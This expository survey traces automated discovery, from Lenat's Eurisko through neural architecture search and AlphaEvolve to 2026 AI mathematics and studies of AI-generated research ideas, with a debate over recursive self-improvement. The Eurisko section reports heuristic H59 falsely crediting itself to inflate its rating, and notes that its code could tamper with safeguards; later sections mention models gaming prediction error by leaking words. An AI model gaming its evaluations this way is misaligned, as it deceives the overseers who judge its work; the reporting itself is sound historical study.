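Finally, Eurisko ran out of things to try in Traveller. It had given the game its own agenda of tasks, separate from the one for other games. That agenda shrank as the tasks ran out, and some days later the program merged it back into the general one. This may have been due more to the game than to Eurisko, because a fixed rulebook has only so many loopholes. People had to write the 1982 rules before Eurisko had new loopholes to find.

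### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly rose to a rating of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. When they monitored it, they found that after other heuristics produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rated heuristics partly by what they had discovered, so H59's rating kept going up although it had discovered nothing.

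The Traveller fleets exploited loopholes too, but a loophole that won simulated battles could also win real ones. H59 instead falsified the records that Eurisko used to judge its heuristics. Every heuristic could read and change Eurisko's code, so heuristics could have tampered with any safeguard written in that code too. Lenat finally put a small part of the program in protected code that the rest couldn't modify. This stopped the cheating but also prevented Eurisko from improving that part.

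Another heuristic was to delete all heuristics written by the machine, on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko happened to delete this one among the first, which stopped the deletions.

### Three explanations for the limits

Lenat and Brown emphasize representation, as Lenat did in his later diagnosis of AM. Lenat meant Eurisko's slots to suit heuristics the way Lisp had suited AM's first mathematical concepts. Once a program's ideas no longer fit the language used to represent them, its search stalls until someone extends that language.

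Eurisko's record supports this fairly well. Edits to heuristics began to work as the pieces of code got shorter. When Eurisko modified Lisp programs, it succeeded only with those that had already been broken up into slots. In circuit design, it quickly rediscovered the diode and a standard transistor, both short expressions in the language Lenat's team had given it. The record doesn't establish that Eurisko could have kept extending its language on its own. It created some slots, but people took years to make the crucial change from 60 lines to three.

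Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had spent some hours using Eurisko and was writing a similar program, Cyrano. He argued that a good starting language isn't enough, because discovery is a cycle in which each new set of concepts has to serve as raw material for the next. Suppose a program has 100 concepts and one way of combining two of them. It can make at most 10,000 new concepts. If it can combine those too, it can make about 100 million in the next round. But if the new concepts are in a form the program can't use, it has to stop at 10,000.

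Haase's main example was AM's Canonize operation, which had turned collections of the same size into identical bags of Ts and so led to numbers. AM used Canonize only once. The operation could recognize only a few simple kinds of change to a list, such as adding or reordering elements, and the numbers it produced had no structure of that kind for it to work on. AM also did not explicitly represent the fact that it had sorted collections by size. Haase designed Cyrano to create the classes themselves, such as the class of all lists with five elements, and to carry operations over to them. Joining two lists would then become adding two numbers, and the program could then sort the numbers into classes in the same way.

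This account is more precise than Lenat and Brown's because it explains which heuristics should lead to a dead end and why, but the evidence for it is thin. Haase wrote in 1986 that an early version of Cyrano, which stayed close to Lenat's designs, reproduced about half of the performance Lenat had reported for AM. The redesigned program was still under development in 1987, and Haase still expected its more advanced discoveries, such as modular arithmetic, to come later. He also agreed with Lenat that building new vocabulary wouldn't be enough. As the vocabulary grows, the old ways of searching it work less well, so a program must eventually revise them too.

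Lenat himself came to a third view, that programs like Eurisko run out of ideas because they have too little knowledge. People can often get past an obstacle by drawing an analogy with something unrelated, but Eurisko had almost no knowledge outside the subject it was working on. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form a program could reason with. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence.

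Lenat's diagnosis could still be right despite Cyc's failure, because knowledge may be necessary but not sufficient, or Cyc may have stored it in the wrong form. But the diagnosis doesn't fit Traveller very well. Lenat had written that Eurisko did well there partly because it had no common sense, and so few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. Human players reasoned from real navies and arrived at sensible designs that lost. Lack of knowledge seems a better explanation for subjects in which a program can't easily test every odd idea. Lenat also pointed out that even a good simulator limits what a program can discover. A program that experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but it won't discover Einstein's.

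Of the three explanations, the one about representation has the most direct support, and Haase's version improves on it. Neither version is needed to explain why the search for Traveller fleets ended, because Eurisko may have already found most of the good designs.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eurisko came up again in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated on a blog whether an AI could suddenly improve itself to far beyond human ability. A book by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues collects the debate. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built. He argued that it stalled because it lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Eurisko could change its heuristics, but it didn't understand why they worked.

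Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was ignoring the lesson Lenat had drawn. Lenat had concluded that a program's design matters less than people think, and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. If so, a program that redesigns itself shouldn't gain much, and a sudden takeoff is less likely. Hanson admired Cyc and expected that any serious AI project would want to import its knowledge.

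People had been having this argument for at least ten years. *Re: Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list message, answers much the same objection by saying that Lenat was wrong. It argues that he had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with a lot of small ones.

Hanson's general point has held up better than his example, Cyc. He expected AI systems able to use Cyc to arrive well before systems able to learn from ordinary writing, but language models acquired vast knowledge from ordinary writing, and Cyc played no comparable part. Knowledge did matter enormously, but hand-written rules were the wrong way to supply it. Absorbing so much text efficiently also required new designs, such as the Transformer, and this counts against the idea that design is overrated.

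Eurisko doesn't settle the larger question. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or take off when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to improve at anything like a human pace. Eurisko stalled, or at least slowed down, which fits his argument. But Hanson would also have expected that, and a program that stalls can't show what would happen to one that doesn't. Eurisko also wasn't a pure test of self-improvement, because Lenat weeded out bad heuristics every morning.

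### The recovered source code

For about 40 years, hardly anyone could check Lenat's claims, because he didn't publish Eurisko's code and later said he hadn't kept a copy. Some people suggested rebuilding the program from his papers. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* instead proposes testing whether well-known methods could have won the tournament, partly because Yudkowsky worried that rebuilding Eurisko might be dangerous. Lenat argued that random or exhaustive search had little chance in so large a space, but he didn't compare Eurisko with a simple program that makes small changes to a fleet and keeps the winners. If such a program did as well, the heuristics Eurisko wrote would deserve little credit for the win.

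The code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat died. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it by searching for file names from Lenat's thesis. The files were in a public archive of Stanford's old AI computer, where a password had protected them while Lenat was alive. They included AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller. Another programmer soon got Eurisko running with almost no changes, and anyone can now run it in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat used.

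Eurisko existed and it runs, which not everyone had taken for granted, but that doesn't yet replicate its results. Lenat did much of his later work at Xerox, in a copy of the system that he kept going for years. That copy is probably lost, so the recovered files may not match the version that designed the fleets. Nobody seems to have published a study that repeats the Traveller search with the recovered files, with or without a person weeding out bad heuristics.

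## Searches scored by a computer, from network design to proofs

Lenat had to weed out Eurisko's bad rules himself, which limited how much the program could do without him. In later systems a program did all the scoring, so they could test thousands of candidates without human review. People still chose what a candidate could look like and what earned a high score, and in the early systems those choices determined much of the result.

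### Searching for network designs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and someone has to decide how many layers to use, how large to make them and how to connect them. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, gave these decisions to a second network, the controller. It wrote out a design one choice at a time. A program then built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy on images left out of training. After each batch of $m$ designs, the training program moved the controller's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

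$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{design } k)$$

where $R_k$ is the score of design $k$, $b$ is a running average of earlier scores, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the controller produces that design. Choices from an above-average design become more likely, and choices from a below-average one less likely. So this ideator, unlike one that draws from a fixed distribution, could get better during the run.

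The main test was CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The search trained 800 networks at a time, each on its own graphics processor, and tried 12,800 designs. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), reports that the work used 800 processors for three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 processor-days. The final network got 3.65% of the test images wrong. The closest comparable human design got 3.74% wrong, and the best human design in the comparison, which used a technique that wasn't available to the search, got 3.46% wrong.

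People did more of the design work than the headline suggests. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters (small pattern detectors) from lists of four values each. Its best network had an error of 5.50%. When the controller could also choose the stride (how far a filter moves at each step), the search space was larger and the error was slightly worse, at 6.01%. Zoph and Le then allowed two layers that shrink the image, at positions they had picked, and had the controller design blocks of three layers instead of single ones. That brought the error down to 4.47%. Zoph and Le then lowered it to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer themselves.

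The search did better on language, where the controller designed a recurrent cell, a unit that a network applies to one word after another while carrying a memory forward. The search could try at most 15,000 of about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible cells. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a small collection of newspaper text, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The cell also improved letter-by-letter text prediction and, slightly, translation. The controller's best designs beat the best ones from a random search.

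But Zoph and Le had based their search space on the LSTM, the standard recurrent cell, including its memory variables. In 2017 other researchers published the Transformer, which has no recurrent cell, so a search over recurrent cells could not have found it, however long it ran.

Later methods needed far less computing, and many papers reported better and better results. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much of the improvement came from clever searching. They drew designs at random, started training many of them and stopped the weak ones early. On CIFAR-10 this method misclassified 2.85% of images, compared with the 2.89% published for ENAS, a leading search method. On the newspaper text it reached a perplexity of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS that they couldn't reproduce. Another leading method, DARTS, still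 did better than random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Those comparisons had let random search try only a few designs, or had wasted its computing budget by training every candidate to the end. A second version of random search, in which all the candidates shared one set of trained parameters, set a new record on the newspaper text.

Random search can only do this well if the space is full of good designs. By 2019 researchers had narrowed the space to small blocks of layers that fit into a ready-made template, so they had done most of the design work before the search began. Dietterich had similarly suspected that AM's operations for making concepts generated a space in which almost any search would succeed. Li and Talwalkar's result doesn't overturn Zoph and Le's comparison with random search, which used a different and less refined space.

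Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences, and none supplied everything needed to repeat its results exactly. Most of the papers reported only the best design, apparently from a single run. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their own search with different random numbers, the results varied noticeably, so some of the small margins reported in this literature were probably due to luck.

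### Learning rules found by evolution

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a much wider search, which started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept the ones that learned best. It found neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting each parameter in whichever direction lowers the error. Some runs started instead from an existing algorithm. When a task made overfitting likely, the search added something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When learning had to be fast, it added a learning rate that fell over time.

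It's impressive that random edits got this far, but people had been using all of these techniques for years. The search rediscovered them, much as AM rediscovered prime numbers. Its results were good evidence that the method worked, but they were of little use to anyone who already knew the techniques.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used program search to look for something new, and found an optimizer that people adopted. They called it Lion. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, its rule is

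$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta m + (1-\beta)g\big)$$

where $g$ is the current gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), $m$ is a running average of earlier gradients, $\beta$ sets the mix of the two and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam and its variant AdamW adjust the step for each parameter according to how large its gradients have been. Lion keeps only the sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. As *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) points out, this saves memory, because Lion needs one running average for each parameter and Adam needs two.

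On one large image dataset, Lion needed up to five times less computing for pre-training, and for image generators it needed up to 2.3 times less than Adam. Google put it into the model that predicts which search ads people will click on. Lion is a useful idea by a fairly demanding standard, since it worked on tasks well beyond the ones used in the search. But Chen and colleagues found that its advantage grew with the number of examples processed at each step, and was small or not statistically significant in some settings. On language models, Lion did about as well as Adam or somewhat better, and it hasn't replaced AdamW.

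Lion was found through tests on proxy tasks, which are small stand-ins for real training runs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, warns that a rule found this way will carry over only if the small tasks resemble the real one in the ways that matter, including scale and hardware. Nobody can be sure of that without trying the rule at several sizes.

### How AlphaEvolve works

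These searches either made random edits or learned to choose from a menu. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gets its edits from language models, which know a great deal about programming and mathematics before the search starts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A user writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change and supplies an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude.
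2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of lines to find and lines to replace them with. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, provides quantity, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, provides occasional better suggestions.
4. The evaluator scores the edited program. It can begin with small, easy tests, so that broken programs don't use up much computing.
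5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, where it may become a parent in turn.

The paper illustrates the format with the task of improving a program that classifies images. The language model makes the network deeper and replaces the optimizer Adam with AdamW, changes that any machine learning engineer might suggest. Not every edit has to be original, because good edits can accumulate. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes, many of them far from obvious, to produce the program that found its best-known mathematical result.

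FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, changed one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small language model. Larger models didn't improve its results. AlphaEvolve edits programs of hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of suggestions and does better with better models. Because it needs fewer suggestions, it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single candidate, while FunSearch had a limit of 20 minutes on one processor. A hundred hours is enough to train a small network but far too little to train a leading language model.

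These searches still need a person who can specify what counts as a good solution. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints and ways of scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. Both reports are believable, because it's easy to write an evaluator that counts the spheres in an arrangement and much harder to write one for a problem whose requirements only become clear when a program violates them.

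### What AlphaEvolve gained, and whether it compounds

AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's own systems are the clearest case so far in which a language model helped to make its successors cheaper.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Over a year of use |
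| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | Time it |
| Code for attention, a central operation in Transformers | Up to 32.5% faster | Compare outputs and time it |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Removes unnecessary bits | Verify that the circuit still computes the same function |

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for such matrices on a method from 1969.

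According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), other researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove that certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately. The website Live in the Future credits AlphaEvolve with cutting DNA sequencing errors by 30% and quantum circuit errors tenfold. The method has also spread beyond Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

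The gains inside Google are lasting, but they don't grow by themselves. The scheduling rule saves the same 0.7% each year. The faster multiplication code makes each training run about 1% shorter, and it would take 69 separate improvements of that size to halve the time. The amount that improving any one part of the system can save is also limited. If making one piece of code 23% faster shortened training by 1%, that code must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved only that 5%.

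AlphaEvolve is part of a feedback loop, since it helped to train Gemini, and better Gemini models make AlphaEvolve better. But a 1% saving makes only a tiny difference to how good the next model is. Google Cloud's later product page for AlphaEvolve gives the same 0.7%, 23% and 1%, with no figures from a second round. This evidence suggests that the gains were one-off improvements that people could combine. AlphaEvolve also shortened some engineering work from weeks to days, which could matter more than the 1% if engineers' time is what limits progress.

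### The mathematics of 2026

Results from the autumn of 2026 weakened one reason to expect the gains to run out, which is that AI systems might only recombine human ideas. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, in slightly fewer than the usual $n \log n$ steps. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that some polynomials can't be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications.

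Experts had worked on these famous problems for decades, so the models can't have been repeating a solution from their training data. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs go far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Calling that recombination would mean applying the word to most human mathematics as well.

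A narrower version of the claim still holds. People posed all of these problems, and Alpöge also helped guide the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence so far of AI systems asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. AM, by contrast, came up with Goldbach's conjecture by itself but had no way to prove anything.

### Patel's argument

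Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks AI development is about to change as mathematics has. He was still "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

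The argument starts from how fast AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. Patel accepts Ord's point about questions but, unlike Ord, concludes from it that AI got this far without being able to ask good ones.

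Patel then argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they value a proof largely for the concepts that come with it. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it will use a trick that nobody can explain. So working through a huge list of well-defined possibilities could be a very good way to improve AI, even though it would be a rather poor way to do mathematics.

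Patel thinks that good ideas in AI tend to come from persistence and from connecting nearby fields, both of which suit language models. For example, researchers already knew about attention before it became the main component of the Transformer, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

This is a good argument that the Transformer was within reach of a system that tries many combinations, but weaker evidence that the system would have recognized it. There were many other promising ingredients in 2015, and it is much easier to name the right ones afterwards, so Lenat's phrase for heuristics, "compiled hindsight", fits this example too.

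Others who follow the field closely expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert argues that AI is speeding up its own development but that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

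### Checking a proof and testing a training idea

The main objection to Patel's argument is that mathematics has a nearly perfect evaluator and AI research doesn't. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified it in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the files, two programs confirmed that the theorem was the right one, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The programs could check the proof without an explanation of it, and Rubinstein's own explanation, 265 pages long, was still unfinished.

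A test of a training idea gives a noisy score instead of a yes or no, because two runs of the same method with different random numbers get slightly different scores. Suppose a change improves the average score by half the standard deviation between such runs. A team would have to train each version about 32 times for the measured difference to be about twice its standard error. If the improvement were half as large, they would need four times as many runs.

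Noise also becomes a bigger problem as a search gets larger. If a thousand changes all do nothing, the best of them will still look about 3.2 standard deviations better than average by chance. A sound proof checker avoids this problem because it rejects every wrong proof, even if someone submits a million.

A search can still work despite this noise if it tests in stages. For example, it can run each of the thousand changes once, then run the ten best 32 more times each with new random numbers. The second stage adds about a third more runs and eliminates most of the changes that scored well by luck.

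A score can also be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Cindy Wu raised a version of this objection when she wrote that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that good measures already exist. Pre-training is meant to reduce prediction error on held-out text, so lowering that error is progress in pre-training. Other tests could cover more general abilities, for example by measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or checking whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

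Patel is right that AI research has more usable measures than most sciences. But even prediction error can be gamed, as Si and colleagues found when their models lowered it by leaking upcoming words. Some of the proposed tests would also be very slow. For example, training a new model on 300-year-old books would take too long to repeat for every idea in a search.

Patel's best reply is that useful learning methods tend to be general, so they should carry over from small tests to large models. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it also worked for ordinary text and images. They developed reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on school mathematics and simple coding, and those methods also spread. Data seems to follow the same pattern. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs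 from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from general methods of filtering and generating text.

These methods became famous because they worked everywhere, so they can't show how often a promising small result holds up at larger scale. The optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested are a fairer sample, and most of their advantage over AdamW disappeared as the models grew. Small tests can also underestimate a method, as they did with the Transformer.

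Some parts of AI development are much closer to mathematics. All of AlphaEvolve's gains in Google's systems came from work such as scheduling, circuit design and faster code for a fixed calculation. An engineer can check that a faster multiplication routine gives the right answers and then time it, without training a new model. Patel's prediction looks most plausible for this work, although the 5% ceiling shows how quickly the gains from one piece of it can run out.

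Researchers usually test new learning methods at several small sizes and extrapolate. This works well enough for them, and AI systems could do far more of it. But only a full-size training run can confirm that a method works at that scale, and even the richest companies can afford few of those. They can test many changes in the same run, but then they can't easily tell which ones helped, especially since the gains overlap.

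## How experts rate AI research ideas before and after they are tried

When testing is expensive, researchers have to choose which ideas to test, usually from written proposals alone. If experts could spot the useful ideas from the proposals, a model could write thousands of them and researchers would need to test only the best few. Two Stanford University studies tested how well experts can do this. In the first, experts rated proposals written by people and by a language model. In the second, other experts spent up to three months carrying out some of those proposals.

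### Rating the proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to write one proposal each. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, also wrote proposals. Then 79 researchers, including 24 of the 49 writers, rated the proposals without knowing where each came from.

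All the proposals were about prompting, which means improving a finished model's answers by changing the text it receives. Researchers can test prompting ideas without much hardware, and some have been very useful, such as getting models to reason step by step.

The team took several steps to make the comparison fair. A model choosing freely might pick safer topics than people do, so each person picked one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy, and the program wrote a proposal on the same one. Everyone followed the same template and saw the same example. Writing style could also have revealed which proposals were the AI's, so a language model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

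For each topic, the program looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament in which Claude judged one pair at a time. On pairs of real conference submissions, Claude had picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71% of the time. Si also picked 49 of the program's ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the program's own top choices.

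| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, program's choice | AI ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The lead in novelty held up whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The lead in excitement was less certain, and the differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily be due to chance.

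The human ideas probably weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. So the program's ideas beat the experts' ordinary ideas, and the advantage was clear only on novelty.

The ratings are also of doubtful value because the reviewers hardly agreed with each other. The team split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's ratings to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers at two big AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time, but they were reading finished papers with results.

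The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) but only weakly with their feasibility scores (0.10). Reviewers complained that some AI proposals were vague about how to carry out key steps, used unsuitable data or needed far too much computing power. The human proposals tended to be closer to existing work. One reviewer didn't expect a groundbreaking result from one human proposal but thought "it will probably work".

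### 4,000 tries and 200 ideas

The duplicates matter at least as much as the ratings for judging whether ideas run out. The team found them with a small model that turns each idea into a list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings get similar lists. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

The prompt listed the titles of all the ideas so far and told Claude not to repeat them, but Claude repeated them anyway. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, and the total levelled off at about 200 before any experiments were run. The team chose the 0.8 threshold by looking at examples, so the exact total means little, but the levelling off suggests that another 4,000 tries would have added very few new ideas. Other prompts or a different model might have done better.

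### Carrying the proposals out

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out the proposals. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. Of the 66 who signed up, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, read the papers and code. Each project got four or five reviews.

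| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Experts rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterwards. The human ideas' scores stayed nearly the same, except for a drop of 0.6 in the overall rating. The AI ideas' scores fell by a point for novelty and by almost two points on each of the other three measures.

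The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores is much stronger than the evidence that the human ideas ended up ahead. The difference between the drops is unlikely to be due to chance on every measure. But the human ideas' final lead isn't statistically significant when each project counts as one data point. It becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but that analysis is weaker because reviews of the same paper aren't independent. The difference between the drops is easier to detect because each idea is compared with its own earlier score, so it matters less that some ideas were much better than others to begin with.

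The AI ideas lost their advantage, but this study doesn't show whether the human ideas were better. Neither group did very well, with even the human ideas averaging about 4 out of 10 overall.

### Why the scores fell

Reviewers rating a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and many assumed that it would. One wrote that an AI idea called "Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting" would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. After the experiments were run, the scores depended heavily on the results. For example, a method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" got a low score because it did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy.

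Reviewers of the completed projects also criticized weak baselines, unusual measures of success and heavy computing requirements far more often than reviewers of the proposals had. A plan to compare a method "with existing approaches" may seem adequate until reviewers see which approaches were left out.

After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point, while the human ideas' scores did not fall. This is perhaps the strangest change, because the people carrying out the ideas weren't allowed to change the central method. Some of the AI ideas' apparent novelty may have come from how they were described, which is easier for reviewers to recognize when they can compare the description with working code.

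The people running the projects changed about three details per project in both groups, such as the dataset or the number of examples. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, they also replaced the human judges the proposal had called for with automatic scoring, to save time and money. One of these proposals, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had impressed reviewers largely because native speakers were going to rate the output, and later reviewers complained that nobody had done so. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further when the team left those six out. The swap was also partly due to a flaw in the ideas, since the instructions had asked for projects that could be finished in three months.

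Less careful work on the AI ideas probably wasn't a large factor. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, but the reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for code quality and for sticking to the original proposal.

### Luck, scope and an old model

Some of the drop may be due to luck in which ideas people happened to carry out. The AI ideas in the second study had started with an average of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas had started at 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all human ideas. When ratings are this noisy, unusually high or low ones tend to move back toward the average on a second reading, even if nothing happens in between. If those differences were entirely noise, they would account for about 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the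 human ideas on effectiveness, leaving a full point unexplained. On novelty, this kind of luck explains almost nothing.

Both studies covered only prompting, which is a bigger limitation because an idea about how to train a model might be harder or easier to judge before it is tried. They also compared averages, but a search for useful ideas depends on its best results, and 24 projects provide little evidence about the best idea in a thousand.

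Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also two and a half years old by the end of 2026, and much stronger models had replaced it, so the size of the drop in its ideas' scores is a poor guide to how a current model's ideas would do. The finding that the ratings were poor predictors is less likely to be out of date, because the raters were people. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before it was tried mostly correlated only weakly with its scores afterwards. For the excitement of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, meaning that proposals rated as more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores as papers.

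### The kinds of ideas models propose

Both Stanford studies scored ideas one at a time, so the scores don't show whether a model keeps proposing the same sort of thing. The duplicates suggest that it can, even when each proposal is reasonable. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for such tendencies in newer models.

The researchers started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each one, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that it seemed to build on. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed an idea. GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the ideas, human and AI, into seven types of motivation and seven types of method. On 150 test papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

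The models' ideas involved connecting or combining existing work much more often than the published ideas did. A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12% of the published ideas, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Published ideas mainly combined or unified existing methods 5% of the time, compared with 23% to 39% for the models.

To measure the whole gap, the team used the total variation distance,

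$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\,|P(c)-Q(c)|$$

where $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of human and AI ideas in category $c$. This is the fraction of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human pattern. For motivations, it was 0.35 for the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.52 for the furthest. The models' ideas were also more concentrated. The published papers were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over six types of motivation, while the models' ideas were equivalent to between three and four and a half.

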